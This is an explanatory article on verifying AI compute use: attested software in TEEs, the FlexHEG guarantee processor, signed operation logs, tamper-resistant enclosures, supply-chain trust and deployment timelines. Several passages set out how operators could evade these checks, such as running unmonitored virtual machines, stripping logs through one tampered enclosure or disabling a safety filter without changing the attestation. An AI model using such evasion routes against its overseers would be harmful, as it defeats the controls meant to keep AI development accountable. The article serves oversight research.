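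Companies also have a strong commercial reason to use TEEs. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and a smaller company, Tinfoil, already use them to show customers that nobody at the company can read their requests. This requires them to attest their software and let outsiders examine it, which is much of what an AI auditor would need. Gloria Z hopes regulators can build on systems that companies already have a reason to pay for. The main cryptographic alternative, a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced an answer, slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

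An attested hash is useful only if the auditor knows what the software does. The auditor has to review the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. This works best if anyone can build an identical program from the source, but many programs come out slightly different each time they are built. Developers may also refuse to show code that contains trade secrets.

Frequent updates make this harder. Gloria Z cites frequent model changes as a reason not to build chips that can run only one fixed model. Software in a TEE is easier to replace, but every change gives it a new hash, so a developer that updated its software twice a week would need about 100 reviews a year. The auditor could reduce this work by keeping the monitoring program separate and reviewing only that. But the monitor would then have to recognise the weights and data inside the developer's changing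 code, which is the same unsolved problem that workload certificates face.

The measurement can also miss settings that affect a program without changing its hash, a risk the security company Trail of Bits emphasised in its audit of WhatsApp's system. An operator might use such a setting to switch off a safety filter without changing the attestation.

Even a flawless monitor covers only the virtual machine it runs in, and the operator could start another one on the same server without the monitor. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the operator secretly used 1% of this capacity, it would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed. The auditor therefore still needs a reliable account of all the computing power used, which signed counters could provide. However, detailed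 performance counters can leak secrets from inside a TEE, because the counts for some operations depend on the data. Totals over longer periods would reveal less but also make a short undeclared job harder to notice.

### What already works

The private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil are the most mature examples of remote attestation for AI. They attest the software that handles a customer's request, and Google and Apple have described extending the protection to AI chips. None of these services accounts for anything else the operator's chips do.

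The UK AI Security Institute used existing confidential computing technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. According to Baker and colleagues, the pilot ran confidential safety evaluations. They also mention a tool for workload certificates, released as open source in 2023, but describe it as a limited version of the idea.

Research on checking an operator's declared workloads is at an earlier stage. Gloria Z reported in June 2026 that work on TEE-based protocols had used a small model inside a CPU's protected area. The protocols still needed testing with frontier models, which are too large for a single TEE, and on the software companies use to serve them.

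## FlexHEG: a tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip

Signed counters and workload certificates rely on security features inside the AI chip, which the manufacturer designs and largely keeps secret. A Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG) would move this work to a separate guarantee processor with a public design. The guarantee processor would share a protective enclosure with the AI chip, monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, and sign claims about how the operator used it.

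*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed FlexHEG for agreements between states with no third party they both trust to inspect their AI programmes. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) compared ways to build it. Petrie and Aarne did that study for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British research funder where FlexHEG's other two designers, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, worked.

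### Inside the enclosure

In the original design, each enclosure holds an AI chip, its memory and a guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through an interlock, a component that the guarantee processor can read and control. The guarantee processor can therefore read the chip's instructions and the data it exchanges with other chips. It can also encrypt outgoing data so that only certain chips can read it, and block transfers that would break a rule.

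A separate processor is easier to audit than an AI chip because it is smaller and simpler, and publishing its design gives away no trade secrets about the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that the interlock can treat the AI chip mostly as a black box, so the interlock's developers need less help from the chipmaker. But the interlock has to keep up with the speed of the chip's connections, so a faster chip may need a new interlock.

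Only enforcement requires blocking. To report usage, the guarantee processor just has to observe the chip and sign what it finds.

### From a calculation to a signed claim

Suppose a developer wants to prove to a verifier abroad that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Under the two FlexHEG proposals, the claim would take shape roughly like this:

1. The operator switches the chips off and on again to clear their memory. Each guarantee processor creates a random identifier for the session and sets its count to zero.
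2. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches a log of every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a count for each. The receiving guarantee processor adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher count.
4. When the finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the log and signs a certificate.
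5. The operator reviews the certificate and sends it to the verifier. The guarantee processor never contacts anyone without the operator's permission.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate chain, and confirms that the guarantee processor was running approved code.

Keeping a separate entry for each chip prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 40 units of work and sends the result to chip B, which performs 30 units and sends a result back. Chip A then performs another 10. If the chips kept only a running total, A would send 40 and get back 70. It would then add its own 40 and the last 10, and arrive at 120. The log instead lists 50 for chip A and 30 for chip B, which gives the correct total of 80. An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips is only about 30 megabytes.

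The certificate doesn't have to include the log. In simplified form it could be

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}\bigl(sk,\; n \,\|\, h \,\|\, H(W) \,\|\, \text{"}C < 10^{25}\text{"}\bigr)$$

where $n$ is the verifier's nonce, $h$ the hash of the guarantee processor's firmware, $H(W)$ the hash of the model's weights and $C$ the total in the log. The verifier learns that this model is below the threshold, but not how many chips trained it or on what data. Totals from on-chip counters can't support such a claim, because they don't show which chips worked on which model.

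An operator could try to hide computation from an earlier run by importing its weights as ordinary training data. The guarantee processor therefore logs the hash and size of everything that comes from outside. An auditor can later confirm that they inspected the data matching that hash, or the system can impose a long delay before the chips use it. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP and its results had to wait three months before re-entering a cluster, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs and at least 27 months of waiting.

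The count in step 2 is the least certain part. The interlock monitors what enters and leaves the AI chip, but the arithmetic happens inside it. Petrie and Aarne assume that the guarantee processor can keep count, perhaps from the chip's performance counters, instructions or power use. If the figure comes from the chip's own counters, the verifier has to trust the closed chip. Counting from the instructions relies less on the chip, but the count is accurate only if the chip carries them out as written.

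One way to check is to have the developer's software declare each calculation and the guarantee processor redo a random sample. A Blackwell GPU has 192 main computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to redo the work of one of them. If it rechecked one calculation in 192 and the operator had falsely described 1,000, it would have a better than 99% chance of catching at least one. But the processor would need to see the chip's real data, and a cluster of 100,000 chips might produce a gigabyte of declarations every second. Petrie and Aarne expect this kind of checking to need significant research before anyone can deploy it.

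### Ways to build it

The guarantee processor's job could also fall to hardware that data centres already have. The faster options generally give weaker protection:

| Where the checks run | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software in a TEE on the server's main processor | Needs no new hardware | The operator can run other software outside the TEE |
| New firmware for processors already on the AI chip | Sees the chip's internal state | Needs the manufacturer's help, and outsiders can't easily audit a closed chip |
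| Add-on hardware, such as a replacement network card | Could work with existing chips from several makers | Easier to separate from the AI chip |
| A guarantee processor built into the AI chip or its circuit board | Has the best access to data and is hardest to remove | Takes longest, and does nothing for chips already sold |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for outside developers to start. The card connects a server to the rest of the cluster, and modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. Amazon fits its own network cards to servers with Nvidia GPUs, so replacing the card is practical.

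But GPUs in the same rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so in Nvidia's NVL72 racks the guarantee processor would miss the exchanges among 72 GPUs. This may matter less for large training runs, which would still have to send data through the network cards. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 72 GPUs would need about 11 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The log could treat each rack as a single chip.

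Encrypting the traffic takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each byte needs about 75 simple operations, of which an H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 per second. Its NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes per second, so encrypting all of that would take

$$\frac{900 \times 10^9 \times 75}{1.98 \times 10^{15}} \approx 3.4\%$$

of the chip's capacity. Encrypting only the 128 gigabytes per second that can leave for the wider network would take about 0.5%. Dedicated encryption circuits would avoid slowing the chip, but they need space and power of their own.

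Only rough targets exist for the cost of a finished system. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators would normally find a cost increase of more than 1% or 2% burdensome, but might accept 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level political support. A development programme outside the chip companies would cost $10 million to $100 million.

Prototypes so far are much simpler than the full design. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They didn't intend it to meet all their security requirements. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that takes detailed measurements of power use. A year later, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attacks, so the argument for its security still relies on analysis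 and experience with smaller devices.

### Who can change the rules

FlexHEG is called "flexible" because governments could change the guarantee processor's software after deployment. Each guarantee processor would install an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it. Suppose nine governments hold keys and an update needs six signatures. Five governments could not impose a new rule, but any four could block any update, including an urgent security fix. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest different voting requirements for different kinds of change.

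For usage reports, operators could decide when to update, because each certificate identifies the software version that produced it and a verifier can refuse certificates from an old version. Operators would need a stronger incentive to install an update that enforces a new rule. Petrie and colleagues propose that a chip could stop working unless its owner installed updates at regular intervals, such as every three months.

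This would give the key holders a great deal of power. As a safeguard, owners could have the right to return any chip to a permanent set of basic rules, such as only a limit on cluster size. But if someone later found a security flaw in that permanent version, the governments couldn't make owners replace it.

### When the operator holds the chip

A verifier can't trust the claim about the model if the operator can open the enclosure and change the count or copy the signing key. Existing confidential computing systems offer only limited protection against such tampering, and researchers with physical access have recovered attestation keys from current server processors.

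Three terms describe how hardware can deal with such attacks. Tamper-proof hardware would keep every attacker out, an ideal the designers have become less optimistic about reaching. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could break into the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne judged that states probably could, though they didn't know how much each device would cost to break.

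Tamper-responsive hardware reacts to an intrusion. For example, the enclosure's walls can contain a fine wire mesh whose electrical properties change if someone cuts through it. Battery-powered sensors detect the change and delete the signing key. Without the key, the guarantee processor can't sign anything more, so the verifier will notice that the processor's reports have stopped. The sensors can also trigger thousands of one-way switches that permanently disable the AI chip.

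Tamper-evident hardware reveals a break-in but does not prevent it. It can be as simple as a seal that nobody can remove and replace without leaving marks, backed up by cameras. It probably needs no battery and doesn't destroy anything, but someone has to inspect it in person. Until they do, an operator who has extracted the key can keep signing false reports.

IBM and Private Machines already sell small tamper-responsive cryptographic processors with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although an older IBM model was broken. An AI chip is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. Petrie and colleagues calculated that a 700-watt chip cooled only through two centimetres of solid copper would be about 42°C hotter than the outside of the enclosure. Air or liquid cooling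 would work better, but it needs openings or pipes that an attacker might use.

Repairs are another difficulty. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If each enclosure held one chip, technicians could replace the chip and enclosure together. An enclosure around an entire rack would be quicker to design, but technicians would have to open it more often, and every repair would give the operator a plausible reason for a broken seal.

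### Commercial, non-state and state adversaries

How much protection an enclosure needs depends on who might attack it. Ansari separates adversaries into three tiers:

| Adversary | Most realistic methods | What the protection has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding reports or licence fees | Weakly protected firmware, disguised workloads and flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than complying |
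| Well-funded non-state groups | Physical attacks on selected chips with equipment they can buy | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States | Specialised laboratories for individual chips, and interference with the supply chain | Make sure cheating leaves evidence |

A state could probably break into any particular chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to break into thousands one at a time. Ansari concludes that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof and should instead meet the standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which tries to ensure that inspectors would detect a country diverting nuclear material but doesn't physically prevent it.

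Petrie and Aarne classify adversaries by whether they are willing to be seen cheating. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it. Their example is Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped build cars that cheated in emissions tests. A state that secretly violates a treaty is also covert, but it has far more people and better equipment. An overt adversary, such as a state that openly abandons a treaty, doesn't mind if everyone knows, so evidence of tampering will not deter it.

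This second division is more useful for choosing an enclosure. Tamper evidence can deter a covert adversary, even a powerful one, because being caught has consequences. Against an overt adversary, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the attacker gets control. Usage reporting mainly has to deal with covert adversaries, because a state that openly refuses to report has already alerted the verifier. This supports Ansari's conclusion for verification, but not for enforcement.

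### How well the nuclear standard fits

Evidence of tampering is most useful for checking claims about total computation. An operator with 10,000 equally busy chips would have to tamper with about 5,000 enclosures to hide half of its computation. Even if inspectors recognised a forged seal only one time in five, each random check would have a 10% chance of exposing the fraud, and 30 checks would raise that chance to 96%.

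Claims about a single model are easier to fake, because FlexHEG's counts travel with the data. An operator could train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then pass the weights through one tampered enclosure that removes the log. The chips that continue the training would count only the later work, so the finished model could receive a certificate for less than 10^25 FLOP even if its training had used nearly twice that. A 200-gigabyte model would pass through a fast network card in about two seconds. If inspectors checked 300 of the 10,000 enclosures, they would have a 3% chance of picking the tampered one.

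The total for all the chips would still include the work on both halves. But the operator could claim to have trained two separate models and present the first half's weights as one of them. To check this, the verifier would need a different kind of evidence, such as the result of re-running the start of the second training run to see whether it began from random weights.

Inspections can also come too late. 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reach 10^25 FLOP in about three days. If an inspector finds a broken seal a month later, the model will already exist. Ansari acknowledges that people can copy a model's weights but not nuclear material. AI chips also don't emit radiation that a border detector could pick up, and the IAEA's system took decades to build.

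Seals are imperfect. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, though they doubt that anyone could do this across a large share of a data centre unnoticed. They also cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder without perfect verification. The convention is a poor example because it has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years after joining.

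The nuclear standard is therefore reasonable for checking how much computing a state has done over several months, if inspectors can visit and the state fears exposure. A rule that has to prevent the training of one particular model needs a stricter standard.

### Chips from a rival's factory

Suppose the United States and China agree to limit training runs and to verify each other's reports. Most of the chips in the United States come from an American company, so China would worry that the company had left a hidden way to change the counts, or had certified keys that didn't belong to any real chip. If China bought the same chips, it would also worry about back doors, which its regulator has already asked Nvidia about.

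Publishing the guarantee processor's design and code would let both sides examine the code, compile it and compare the hash with the one the chips report. But publishing the design wouldn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that inspectors pick finished processors at random, scan their circuits and compare the scans with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an open research problem.

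Sampling for supply-chain attacks works differently from sampling for broken seals. Ansari considers these attacks the most serious threat from states because one hidden change at the factory can affect a whole production run. If every chip has the flaw, inspectors need to scan only one, but they have to recognise the flaw. If the factory altered only a few chips, inspectors would probably have to scan a large number.

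The two sides could also make it harder to plant a useful flaw:

- They could use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. The factory wouldn't know in advance which part of the chip would do what.
- They could put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and accept whatever two of them agree on. Each side could make one and a neutral country the third. If one side controlled two of the manufacturers, it could outvote the other, and even a single bad processor might be able to disrupt the chip.
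- Each side could watch the guarantee processors being made and publish its own list of their public keys. Any difference between the lists would reveal a key that one side hadn't seen, so neither would have to rely on the manufacturer's root key alone.

When the guarantee processor is a separate component, the AI chips would still need watching, because someone could divert them before the factory installs the processor and use them without any monitoring. Building the processor into the AI chip would prevent this, as would designing the AI chip to work only with its own guarantee processor. Both solutions require the chipmaker's cooperation, which the add-on design was supposed to make less necessary.

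In joint development, each state would want its own engineers involved so that it could trust the result, but those engineers could also introduce a subtle weakness for their government to exploit later. Petrie and Aarne admit that such weaknesses may be very difficult to protect against with confidence.

### Verification outside the chip

Baker and colleagues compare verification through an AI chip's own security features with two kinds of device outside it:

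| | What it does | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Log what the chip does | The fullest view of the work | The verifier may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Off-chip network taps | Intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | Could work with existing chips, and designers can make security the priority | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
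| Off-chip analog sensors | Measure power or similar signals to estimate total computing | The same as for network taps | Probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the declared work |

They classify FlexHEG as a network tap. This label fits the version based on a network card, but a guarantee processor built into the AI chip would share the supplier problem of on-chip features. The current probes that Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson tested belong with the analog sensors.

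A network tap doesn't require trusting the AI chip, but it shows less of what happens inside the chip. It can record that one chip sent another 10 gigabytes, and it may also record the instructions that produced the data. Inferring from this traffic whether the cluster did only the declared work is another unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues. If the tap reads the chip's memory for more information, it relies on the chip to return the true contents.

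Baker and colleagues therefore propose combining the three technical methods with protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. They expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until research has advanced considerably, whereas the other three could begin with relatively little preparation.

Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. But if the same company supplied the AI chip, the network tap and the power sensor, one secret arrangement with that company could defeat all three. Using a separate supplier for the guarantee processor is therefore valuable even if the processor has access to less information than the AI chip does.

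### Failure, control and delay

Ansari objects that FlexHEG creates a single point of failure. In Petrie's off-switch design, an attacker has to defeat thousands of small security blocks, but a FlexHEG attacker has to defeat only one guarantee processor. Ansari also accepts that designers can concentrate their defences on a single enclosure, for instance by fitting several sensors that each trigger the response independently. Ansari adds that nobody has yet published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic went through the guarantee processor.

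An enclosure designed to destroy its chip when tampered with can also do so by mistake. If one in 1,000 enclosures raised a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. A hostile state might also look for a way to trigger the alarms across a rival's data centres. Petrie and colleagues require the design to resist such attacks and keep false alarms rare, but they leave it to future engineers to show that it can. A tamper-evident enclosure avoids the problem because it has no self-destruct mechanism.

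The main political objection to FlexHEG is that it gives someone the power to stop a chip. Ansari notes that the IAEA can't shut down a country's reactors remotely, and expects states that import chips to resist giving anyone that ability. The designers try to address this with the shared vote on updates and the permanent basic rules. Baker and colleagues likewise want several parties to approve any enforcement action. These measures would stop one government from acting alone, but a country could still be outvoted.

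A simpler design for usage reports would leave out the blocking function, so the guarantee processor could sign certificates but not stop the chip. The operator could refuse to send a certificate, and the verifier could draw its own conclusions from the refusal. An operator might still fear that a later update would add the blocking function, so the hardware itself would have to make this impossible.

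Time may be the most serious constraint. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished building the next generation of data centres. Their own estimates make that date very unlikely now. An add-on version would take two to four years if it were easy to integrate. A built-in version would displace older chips from the most advanced AI work about 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began work on it. If that work began in January 2027, the older chips would be displaced between late 2030 and late 2034.

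Ansari thinks the opportunity could pass during those years. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so a few governments can insist on new security features. Ansari estimates that this leverage could erode by about 2032 (pessimistically) or 2036 (optimistically), as more countries learn to make such chips and developers get better at training across scattered sites.

The tamper-evident enclosure could arrive first. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years of work, and that operators could start using the result within one to three years. The enclosure wouldn't count operations itself, but it would protect any meter or sensor already inside, including those on chips sold before guarantee processors existed.
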